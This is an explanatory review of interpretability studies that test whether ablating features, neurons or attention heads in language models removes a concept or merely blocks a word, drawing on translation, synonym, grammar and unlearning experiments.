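Qian and Scherrer separated language from content more directly by copying activations between translation prompts in Gemma-3-4B. They replaced the vector at the last token of a prompt that the model translated badly with the vector from a prompt that it translated well. When the well-translated prompt asked for English, copying its vector at layer 16 often switched the output to English. A vector from a prompt about a completely different sentence worked just as well, so the switch came from the language the prompt asked for and not from the content of its sentence.

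Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. On a reading-comprehension test, copying in a vector from the same question in a language the model handled better gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

However, editing features did not reproduce the language switch. At the layer where the switch began, copying whole vectors or their averages put 76 to 97% of outputs into English. Removing features for the original language, adding features for English, or doing both gave English in 0 to 5% of outputs, the same as with no edit. The researchers had checked by hand that these features matched the languages, and making the edit four times as strong didn't help.

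Part of the reason is that the signal was spread across many features. At layer 13, the 50 most relevant features could reproduce 80% of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. At layer 15, where the switch was starting, the top 50 could reproduce only 48%.

This doesn't contradict the French result, because making a model stop writing French may be easier than making it write English when the prompt asks for Chinese. But it does mean that a failed feature ablation is weak evidence that a concept has no single direction. In this case a single direction worked, even though the autoencoder had not captured it in a few features.

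### Grammar shared across languages

Removing a feature can also affect many languages at once. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines categories such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

The researchers used activations from the middle layer to train a separate linear classifier for each combination of grammatical category and language, for example to detect plurals in German. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature influenced each classifier and kept the 32 most influential. For the same category, these sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have it.

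The researchers called a feature multilingual if it appeared in the sets of at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features brought the classifiers close to chance across languages, with an average accuracy of 61% in Llama. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered that average to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop. The classifiers relied much less on features specific to one language.

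The collapse of these classifiers shows that those for different languages depend on common features. It doesn't show that the information about number or gender is gone, because the classifiers, like the frozen language classifiers that Punglia and colleagues tested, had learned from unedited activations. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the features for their influence on the same classifiers that collapsed.

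In a second experiment, the researchers set a single shared feature to an unusually high or low value while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended category in the translation, for example from singular to plural, and rarely changed the others. For some categories, changing one feature wasn't enough. The experiment shows that a shared feature can influence several languages, but it can't show that the model needs this feature to form a plural, because the researchers forced the feature's value.

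The French ablation spares the model's knowledge, while the grammar ablation seems to destroy it in every language. These results are compatible because the researchers removed different things. In a toy model, the activation for "chiens" could be the sum of a part for dogs, a part for plural and a part for French. Removing the French part changes the output language but leaves "dogs" and "plural" in place for comprehension. Removing the plural part affects "chiens", "dogs" and "perros" alike.

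The measurements also differ, since the French experiment tested what the model could do and the main grammar result concerns what a classifier could read. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the text the model wrote. They suggest that representing a concept and producing it are partly separate. The French experiment found the same separation for a whole language.

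### Features that miss the same meaning

If features for meaning are shared between languages, a "dog" feature might be a better target than the vector for the token "dog". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested how reliably such features respond to the same content in different forms.

Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and had native speakers check paraphrases of them. For each pair of texts, Karne measured the overlap between the features active at the last token in Gemma-3-27B, defined as the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either.

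| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that some features respond to meaning, since the texts in the fourth row share only their meaning. But even a paraphrase in the same language changed many of the active features.

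Karne then selected individual features that seemed most likely to have semantic scope. Each had a label describing content, such as "Olympic athletes", and responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. At layer 53 of 62, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. The "Olympic athletes" feature, from layer 40, failed to respond to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier only when it was in Cyrillic.

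Ablating a feature does nothing on sentences that the feature misses. A researcher who ablated a "dog" feature and tested only English and Russian could therefore overestimate its scope. The percentages overstate the gap between languages somewhat, because Karne selected features that responded to English and Russian. The model may also have understood a sentence that the labelled feature missed, since a more general feature may have been active instead. Ablating the labelled feature would then leave the concept available in Serbian through the more general one.

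### "Angry" and "furious"

The most direct check on synonyms comes from neurons. In the feed-forward part of each layer, a neuron is a number that controls how much of a fixed vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Setting the neuron to zero stops the layer from adding that vector.

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to an emotion both in a recording and in a written description. For "angry", they took each neuron's average activation on recordings of angry voices and subtracted its average for the other emotions. They did the same for sentences like "The speaker feels angry", ranked the neurons by each difference, and kept those in the top k of both rankings.

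Such neurons might have responded to the word "angry" rather than to the emotion. To test this, the researchers repeated the selection in Qwen2.5-Omni with synonyms that shared no token with the originals: "furious", "joyful", "sorrowful", "terror" and "revulsion". The new sets overlapped with the original ones by 0.52 to 0.53, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for sets for different emotions. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.52 means they share about two-thirds of their neurons.

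They then deactivated the neurons for all five emotions together and had the model identify the emotion in recordings. The table shows how much accuracy fell relative to the unedited model.

| k | Neurons found with the original words | Neurons found with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 2,000 | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| 4,000 | 18.6% | 16.1% |

Deactivating the same number of random neurons reduced accuracy by 2.2 to 3.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that, at least for this model and task, the neurons are tied to the emotion rather than the word.

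The deactivation result supports this, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Changing the sentences affects only the written side of the selection. Both sets for "angry" must still come from neurons that respond to angry voices, while sets for different emotions start from different recordings. This raises the overlap between sets for the same emotion relative to the overlap between sets for different emotions. Requiring a response to voices had also already excluded many neurons that respond only to a written word.

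Accuracy also fell on three unrelated tasks, involving animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken languages. It dropped by 5.1 to 5.8% with the synonym neurons and by 3.7 to 7.4% with the originals. At k = 1,000, the loss on emotions was therefore only slightly larger than the loss on these tasks, but the difference was clearer at k = 4,000.

The experiment changed the words used to find the neurons but not the words the model had to produce. The model answered with a letter, so the edit can't simply have blocked the word "angry". The result is evidence that a set of neurons can have semantic scope for recognizing an emotion. The researchers didn't test expression, such as whether the edited model could still write "angry" or "furious".

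### How much of the overlap is spelling?

Ait Hou and Hwa found more overlap in neurons for a shared word than for a shared meaning, and they also measured how far word form dominates. Their design varies whether two sentences contain the same word and, separately, whether the words have the same meaning. If spelling and meaning contribute independently, the similarity in each condition is a baseline B, plus a contribution F from form when the word is the same and a contribution M from meaning when the meaning is the same.

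| Condition | Example | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | "bank" for money, twice | B + F + M |
| Same word, another sense | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river | B + F |
| Synonym | "bank" and "lender" | B + M |
| Unrelated word | "bank" and "violin" | B |

The lexical contribution ratio is the second row minus the third, divided by the first row minus the fourth:

R = (F − M)/(F + M)

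At R = 0, form and meaning contribute equally, and at R = 1, meaning contributes nothing. Rearranging the ratio gives F/M = (1 + R)/(1 − R), so R = 0.5 means that form contributes three times as much as meaning, not that form contributes half of the total.

The researchers used 407 English words with several senses and compared neuron activations at each word's last token. The ratio stayed above zero at every layer of all nine models but varied with depth, as its values for six of them show.

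| Model | R at the first layer | Lowest R | F/M at the lowest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, R averaged 0.45, so form contributed about 2.6 times as much as meaning.

The ratio is high at the first layer mostly because it is already 0.71 to 0.89 in the raw token embeddings. Later layers reduce the influence of spelling considerably, but no model eliminates it. The assumption that the effects of form and meaning add up is approximate. The interaction between them was below 0.04 in every model, but the whole range from unrelated words to identical uses in LLaMA-2-70B is only about 0.09.

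Sparse autoencoders did not fully separate the senses of ambiguous words. Of the features active on these words in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% responded about equally to both senses, and a GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many features did hardly any better. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret this as features following the word form. That explanation fits some cases better than it fits their main example, a feature that responded to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on almost half of all inputs. Such a general feature doesn't distinguish between a word's senses, but it isn't tied to the spelling of any one word either.

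The researchers also ablated neurons in GPT-2 by replacing their activations with average values. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Ablating neurons specific to the second sense of a word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Ablating neurons specific to the first sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with the first sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the second. But ablating random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than the effect of random ablation. Ablating neurons that ignored the sense had little effect on sentences with either sense.

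So an ablation can sometimes target one sense of a word and spare another. The researchers did not test whether it would also affect synonyms, which they used only to compare activations.

Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that form outweighs meaning seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding for "angry" and "furious", but the two studies examined different sets of neurons at different tokens. Ait Hou and Hwa compared all the neurons in a layer at the word itself, where its spelling has the most influence. Lin and colleagues averaged over whole sentences and kept only the neurons that distinguished one emotion from the others and also responded to voices. A model can have many neurons that respond to the word "angry" and a smaller group that responds to the emotion. Which group an ablation affects depends on how the researcher selected the neurons and which tokens the edit applies to.

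## Attention heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

Neurons and sparse features describe the activation at a single token position. To repeat or translate a word from earlier in a text, a model also has to move information between positions, which it does with attention heads. Some heads mainly copy a word's tokens and others mainly copy its meaning, so a researcher can remove one kind of head and test whether the model can still do the other kind of copying.

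### How a head copies

At every position, an attention head computes a query, a vector that determines what the head looks for. It compares the query with a key at each position up to that point and gives more weight to better matches. It then adds up the vectors stored at those positions, called values, in proportion to the weights:

output at t = W_O Σ_s a_ts v_s

Here a_ts is the weight that position t gives to position s, v_s is the value at s, and W_O is a fixed matrix that turns the result into a vector for the residual stream.

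Copying takes two attention heads in sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this with the tokens A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B uses this information to attend to C and raises C's score as the next token.

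This procedure works on nonsense as well as on English because it doesn't use the tokens' meanings. For the same reason, it can't translate "pommes de terre" into "potatoes".

### Finding the two kinds of head

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. Their test uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line with the same random tokens followed by "w". A model that copies should continue with "ax". In a corrupted version, the first line contains different tokens, so the model has nothing to copy.

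The researchers took one head's output from the original run, at the last random token before the second "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that raises it has probably passed on the whole word, because a head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" alone. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other expressions. To get a token-copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

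A head could also raise "ax" by copying a run of arbitrary tokens. Some heads raised the second of two random tokens, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. Just before a repeated "windowpane", token heads in Llama-2-7b attend to "window", the first token of the word's earlier occurrence, while concept heads attend to "ane", its last token, by which point the model has read the whole word.

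The concept-copying scores are tiny. The highest in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next is about ten times smaller. Removing many heads together gives stronger evidence.

### Removing one kind at a time

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a list of their English translations, with the last translation missing. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The researchers ablated the highest-ranked heads by replacing their outputs at every position with their average outputs on random documents, and ran 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the heads that copy words and ablating the heads that copy meanings had nearly opposite effects.

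| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into English | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Give a synonym | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Give an antonym | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them as words or by their meaning. The difference between translation and nonsense copying was greatest when about 80 concept heads were removed, out of the model's 1,024 heads.

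Removing the token heads ruins nonsense copying but spares translation, so translation doesn't suffer from just any damage, and that can't be why removing the concept heads selectively harms it. This is the clearest case in which lexical and semantic effects each occur without the other. The paper compares losing the token heads to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

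With 32 token heads removed, the models made similar substitutions when asked to copy text. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", but kept most of the sentence's meaning. Llama-3-8b replaced a Python loop with a shorter expression that does the same thing. These are selected examples, and 32 was the number of removed heads that produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. OLMo-2-7b changed the meaning by writing about rereading the lines instead of rereading comments on them, and only Llama-3-8b produced an equivalent version of the code.

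### Where the separation is weaker

Pythia-6.9b didn't show the same pattern, because removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models, so the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model less accurate at copying nonsense.

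The method finds concept heads using multi-token words, so it might only distinguish long words from short ones. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations in Llama-2-7b with word length held constant, using 256 prompts per task. For single-token French words, removing concept heads harmed translation less than it did for longer words, but still more than it harmed verbatim copying. Token heads may help to translate short words. J-lens ablations use single-token words, for which the two routes are hardest to tell apart.

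Some of the damage to translation could also come from the model losing information about which task to perform, rather than losing meaning. Function-vector heads signal which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving antonyms. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score is also the strongest function-vector head, and removing function-vector heads damages translation too.

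Other models also have small groups of heads that matter for copying meanings. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) identified such heads using a separate dataset for each kind of copying. Removing 11 heads lowered accuracy on concept-level copying to 0.16 in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and removing 29 lowered it to 0.30 in Qwen-7B.

Each of these ablations disables a way of copying for every word at once, so they can't show whether deleting only the concept of a dog would stop the model from producing both "canine" and "perro". In a follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of the concept heads to pick out part of Llama-2-7b's activations. In that part, sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% in the full activations. The token heads'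 weights picked out a part that supports sums about form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Estimating a "dog" direction within the first part might bring a researcher closer to a single concept, because that direction should contain less information about the word's spelling.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

If a model moves meanings between positions, those meanings might not belong to any particular language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They prompted Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian and, in a separate prompt, "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the residual vector at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts. The most likely output depended on which layer they copied.

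| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied vector specifies Italian but not yet "book", so the model gets "lemon" from its own prompt and writes "limone". From layer 17 on, the vector specifies both.

To change the concept without changing the language, the researchers edited a different position, replacing the vectors at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with those from the word for "book" in the other prompt. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese. This worked up to layer 15, after which the final position no longer needed information from the word.

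Two explanations remained. The model might use one representation of "book" for all languages, or it might recognise the German word and apply a rule for translating German into Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the "book" vectors from prompts with five different input languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average is

z_C + (1/5)(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5)

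which leaves the concept intact. If each language had its own version of "book", the average would be a mixture that no translation rule fits. The model translated the average into Chinese with a higher probability than it gave a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Models from the Mistral, Qwen and Aya families also improved with the average over languages.

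The model could also describe the averaged concept. When the researchers inserted the average into a prompt asking for a definition, the model's definition was about as close to dictionary definitions as the one it gave for an ordinary prompt, or closer.

The improvement in translation may overstate how well the model uses the average. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined similar edits in EuroLLM by hand and found that some apparent gains were changes in behaviour, such as choosing another sense of an ambiguous word or translating a word that the model would otherwise have copied because the spelling exists in both languages. The average remains translatable, which is evidence for a shared concept even without any gain. It doesn't show that the vectors for different languages are identical, since the average would also remain translatable if they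 only overlapped a lot.

Dumas and colleagues scored each concept by adding up the probabilities of all the words that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for it. For "shop" in French, these include "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". The total shows that the edit changed which concept the model expressed, but not whether the edit made each synonym more likely.

Feucht and colleagues linked this separation to particular heads. When they copied the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b expressed the Spanish prompt's concept in Chinese. When they copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model expressed the German prompt's concept in English. Changing the language was less reliable than changing the concept. For example, copying the outputs of function-vector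 heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't switch the output from Chinese to Italian.

### Separate heads in sentence translation

These experiments used single words, but in *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar division for whole sentences, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and 20 translation directions. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new sentence to translate. To find heads that set the language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To find heads that preserve meaning, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored each head's normal output and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

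Of the top 5% of attention heads for copying words, only about 23% were also in the top 5% for copying meanings.

Removing 1% of the heads that set the language made Gemma-3-12B unable to keep to the requested language when it translated from English, and it switched between several languages within a sentence. Removing the heads that preserve meaning lowered quality more gradually, and the model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly. When the model translated into English, removing the meaning heads lowered quality more than removing the language heads, and the model kept writing in English in both cases. English seems to be the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages.

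The meaning heads in this study may have a different function from concept heads. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many sentences, which removes the content of any particular sentence. When they added these averages and those of the language heads, the model still translated without instructions, and the averages for one pair of languages mostly worked for another. The meaning heads' averages probably contain something like an instruction to preserve the meaning, whereas concept heads carry the meaning of a specific word.

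Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested whether heads important for translation also matter within one language. In Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, they ablated the ten heads that most favoured correct translations into each of eight languages. Translation scores fell by about twice as much as when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, again more than with random heads. The effect on recognising grammatical sentences was smaller. Ablating translation heads can therefore impair the use of meaning as well as its expression, although the damage from ablating random heads shows that much of the loss isn't specific to these ten.

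Their other evidence suggests that translation doesn't need separate machinery for each pair of languages. Across 18 languages, Llama's multiple-choice scores in the two languages of a pair explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality. Adding the product of the two scores, to capture any interaction, raised this only to 74.1%.

### From a picture to a word

Pictures make the separation easier to see, because a picture of a circle isn't in any language. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B coloured shapes and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. They studied 32 "gaze heads", which fetch information from the part of the image the question is about, and 16 "language heads".

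Each test copied the outputs of one group of heads into the original run from another run with a different image and a different language. If the original run was about to answer "circle" in French and the other "star" in German, the edit could change the shape named in the answer, the language, both or neither.

| Heads whose outputs they copied | Shape changed | Language changed |
|---|---|---|
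| 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| 32 random heads | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The gaze heads' outputs retain some connection to specific words. When the researchers converted them into vocabulary scores, the top word was the shape's English name for every German question and 84.2% of French ones, and its Chinese name for the remaining French questions. The word closest to the concept may come from a dominant language, as with the English words in Claude's readouts. The model still used these outputs to answer in German or French.

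The last three feed-forward layers combine the concept and the language into a word. When Gandikota and colleagues held these layers' outputs at their original values, copying the language heads' outputs changed the language in only 0.9% of cases.

In a further experiment, the direction for an English noun in the vocabulary behaved mostly like a concept or mostly like a word, depending on the depth at which it was added. The researchers added the direction to the residual stream during a German, French or Chinese run. When they added it at layer 26 of 36, the model produced the noun's translation 74.6% of the time and the English word 4.6% of the time. When they added it after the language heads had acted, the model produced the English word 69.2% of the time and the translation 3.8% of the time.

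### What removal at each stage should silence

These results suggest that a model retrieves a concept and selects a language, then produces the word in its last layers. The first two steps can happen in either order. Llama 2 selects the language first when translating, while Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which the concept is retrieved first.

This explains how a model can still translate a word it has been blocked from writing. It can produce "dog" or "perro" by combining the same concept with a different language, so it can write "perro" without writing "dog" first. Blocking "dog" in the last layers leaves both the concept and Spanish available. The English edit that changed Claude's Chinese answer also fits this explanation, since the researchers made the edit in the middle layers, where the model may not yet have put the answer into Chinese.

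The synonyms "perro" and "chucho", an informal Spanish word for a dog, share a language and most of their meaning, so only the last stage separates them. If a model is about to answer "perro" to a question in Spanish, removing each stage should have a different effect on the three words.

| Removed | "Perro" | "Chucho" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed |
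| Spanish as the output language | Suppressed | Suppressed | Available |
| "Perro" in the last layers | Suppressed | Available | Available |

This table is a prediction, and its row for language is the best supported. Setting the language heads in Qwen3-VL to zero made the model answer in English in 62.7% of cases with coloured shapes, but only 23.7% with drawn objects. Suppressing a French feature in Gemma stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood it.

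The head ablations behind the concept row show that losing access to meanings impairs translation and synonyms in general, but they don't test the loss of a single concept. The row for the last layers relies on experiments that added words, and removing a word may not have the opposite effect. Removing "perro" could also make "chucho" less likely if their directions overlap.

The concept may also reach the answer by several routes. In another task, Qwen3-VL had to name a letter inside a shape. Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, but the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases because earlier tokens in the prompt also encoded the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Similarly, ablating "dog" at one position could leave all three words available if the model has already stored the concept at another.

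## What a silenced word shows about the model

After an ablation has removed "dog" from a model's output, a researcher could report that "we removed the concept of a dog" or that "we stopped the model from writing 'dog'". These claims describe the same edit but lead to different predictions about how the model will handle synonyms, translations and questions about barking animals. Which claim the evidence supports depends on what else the edit changed.

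### What counts as erasing a concept

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of such experiments. They treat an explanation of a network as a small causal model that behaves as the network does under matching interventions. For concept erasure, the small model has three variables: the input x, the output y, and a switch z that is 1 if the researcher has ablated the concept and 0 otherwise. Let L(x) be the unedited network's answer and A(x) the degraded answer expected without the concept. Then

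y = A(x) if z = 1 and A covers the input x

y = L(x) otherwise

The ablation succeeds if the edited network gives worse answers on inputs that A covers and its usual answers on all others. Their example for "dog" is a network that captions pictures of dogs inaccurately.

The researcher's choice of A determines whether the experiment is about a word or a concept. If A only requires answers without "dog", the model should still be able to produce "canine", and losing that word would be an unwanted side effect. If A requires the model to be unable to identify the animal, the ablation must also remove "canine" and "perro". The same ablation can pass one test and fail the other, so "successful erasure" means little unless the researcher specifies which inputs the model should fail on.

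Even a completely successful ablation leaves open how the model uses the concept. The switch z in the small model has only two values, and no variable stands for "dog" in one run and "cat" in another. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept and don't describe how. Studying how requires an intervention that gives the concept a different value, such as activation patching or a swap. For example, the France-to-China swap in Claude showed that several computations could take the same edited information as input. Ablating "France" could only have shown that those computations needed something the ablation removed.

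### Four outcomes

Suppose the researcher scores a frozen list of alternative forms along with control words, and also tests tasks that need the concept.

| What happens after the ablation | Strongest justified claim | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" falls, but "canine" and "perro" survive | The direction helps the model produce "dog" in these prompts | The direction does carry the concept, but the estimate was poor or later layers rebuilt what was lost |
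| All listed forms fall, but control words don't | The edit suppresses every tested way of expressing the concept | The edit suppresses a wider topic, such as pets, or only blocks a group of words |
| Everything falls, including control words | The edit disrupts the model's output | The edit did remove the concept, but general damage hides this |
| All listed forms fall, but tasks that need the concept succeed | The model can do these tasks without what the edit removed | The model can solve these particular tasks without the concept |

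If the alternative forms survive, the edit may have been too weak. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) silences groups of neurons that each carry only about half the weight of an abstract pattern or topic. It attributes surviving answers to this incomplete removal, not to a mistake about the pattern. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a researcher can explain any surviving answer this way. It would help to measure how much of the signal the edit removes, and only then look at the answers.

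Ablation often suppresses a concept only partly. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), this happened in every model tested when the concept was ablated at the best single site. Ablating more sites increased the suppression in some models but not in others. One possible reason is that an early ablation shifts the later activations, so a direction estimated on the unedited model no longer fits them. The paper therefore uses its ablations only to support a claim about reading the concept from the activations.

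The word that replaces "dog" is also informative. According to *How Language Models Make Analogies*, a silenced model uses a neighbouring pattern to account for the text instead of producing nothing. If a model without "dog" outputs "canine", it has probably kept the concept and lost a word. If it outputs "wolf", it may have lost part of the distinction between dogs and similar animals. A list of synonyms doesn't record this difference, so the researcher should also look at the new top answer.

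When all the listed forms become less likely, what the researcher can conclude depends on the control words. An unrelated word like "table" can show that the edit didn't damage everything, but related words like "cat" and "leash" are needed to test whether it suppressed pets in general. If the model also fails questions about dogs while still answering similar questions about cats, the researcher has good evidence that the edit affected the use of the concept and not only its expression.

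In the third outcome, the dog words and the control words all become less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so other tokens must have become more likely. These could be nonsense or words in another language.

Intact performance on a task is convincing only if the task is hard to solve without the concept. The model that stopped writing French still understood it, which is fairly strong evidence because comprehension tests are hard to pass by guessing. The question about a barking animal's legs is a weaker test, since "four" is a good guess for almost any pet. Gurnee and colleagues' spider question is better because few familiar animals have eight legs.

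### When the prompt forbids a word

A model can also avoid a word without being edited. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", sometimes followed by an instruction not to mention white bears. Across 17 concepts and 136 contexts, they measured how similar each text was in meaning to the concept.

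| Instruction | Average similarity to the concept | Texts that name the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Do not mention something unrelated, such as flowers | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |

The study reports an increase of 0.012 across matched pairs of texts written with and without the ban (p = 0.008). This is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences (d = 0.23), and asking for the concept had ten times the effect.

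However, texts written under a ban on the concept were 0.0115 less similar to it than texts written under an unrelated ban. Some of the original increase may therefore come from having any prohibition in the prompt. This control is also imperfect, because the model could still name the concept under the unrelated ban, which raises similarity.

The researchers calculated the 0% after excluding suppressed texts that used a banned word. The figure covers 375 texts, compared with 408 in the three conditions without a ban on the concept. The model may have broken the ban in some of the 33 missing texts.

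The main limitation is that the study used prompting, not ablation. Telling a model not to mention white bears puts the concept in its input, so it isn't surprising that classifiers could still detect it in the activations. The study describes its evidence as correlational. It shows that counting banned words can miss a concept that is present inside the model, but not that a concept survives when a researcher deletes its direction.

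*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar pattern in Claude, also using prompts. When Claude copied a sentence with no other instruction, an unrelated concept such as citrus fruits almost never appeared in the J-lens readout. When Claude was told to ignore the concept, the concept sometimes appeared, though less often than when Claude was told to think about it. Telling Claude "don't think about" the concept kept it out of the readout less well than telling Claude to "ignore" it.

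### A higher score without the word

In an informal experiment posted on a forum in July 2026, the author added concepts to Llama-3.3-70B's activations instead of removing them. The author made vectors for 24 concepts, including elephants and secrecy, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then added one part at a time and asked the model what injected thought it noticed. In the final version of the experiment, the model named the concept 80% of the time with the J-space part added and never with the remainder added.

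Yet the remainder made the concept's own token much more likely. Over 32 trials, the token's log-probability on neutral text rose by an average of 13.7 to 21.1, depending on the settings, which multiplies its probability by at least 800,000. The model still never named the concept. A token that starts at a probability of one in a trillion can gain that much and remain very unlikely. The rise was also measured on neutral text, not on the question about injected thoughts, so it may not carry over to the model's answer.

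The contrast between 80% and zero is probably exaggerated, because the author chose the rank, the number of directions counted as part of the J-space, after seeing the results. A first run with six concepts agreed with the author's hypothesis, but a run with 16 concepts reversed the pattern. The author then changed the measure, because random vectors also made the model more likely to say it noticed a thought. The author also tried different ranks and chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest separation. The experiment therefore needs repeating with new concepts at the same rank.

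Another test at that rank combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, in six pairs. The model named a concept in only three of 12 trials, each time the one from the J-space part. This agrees with the main result but is very little data. The split also differs from that of Gurnee and colleagues, who built each J-space part from at most 25 word vectors.

If the result holds, the remainder still contained information about the word, because it raised that word's score. The split therefore separated what appeared in the model's answers from what didn't, rather than a word from its meaning. A concept's absence from the model's answers after an ablation is thus weak evidence that the concept has no effect on the model's computation.

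### When "removed" should read "not said"

Research on unlearning, which retrains a model to forget particular information, faces the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can leave almost no information about it in the output. But the information in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder can't erase it.

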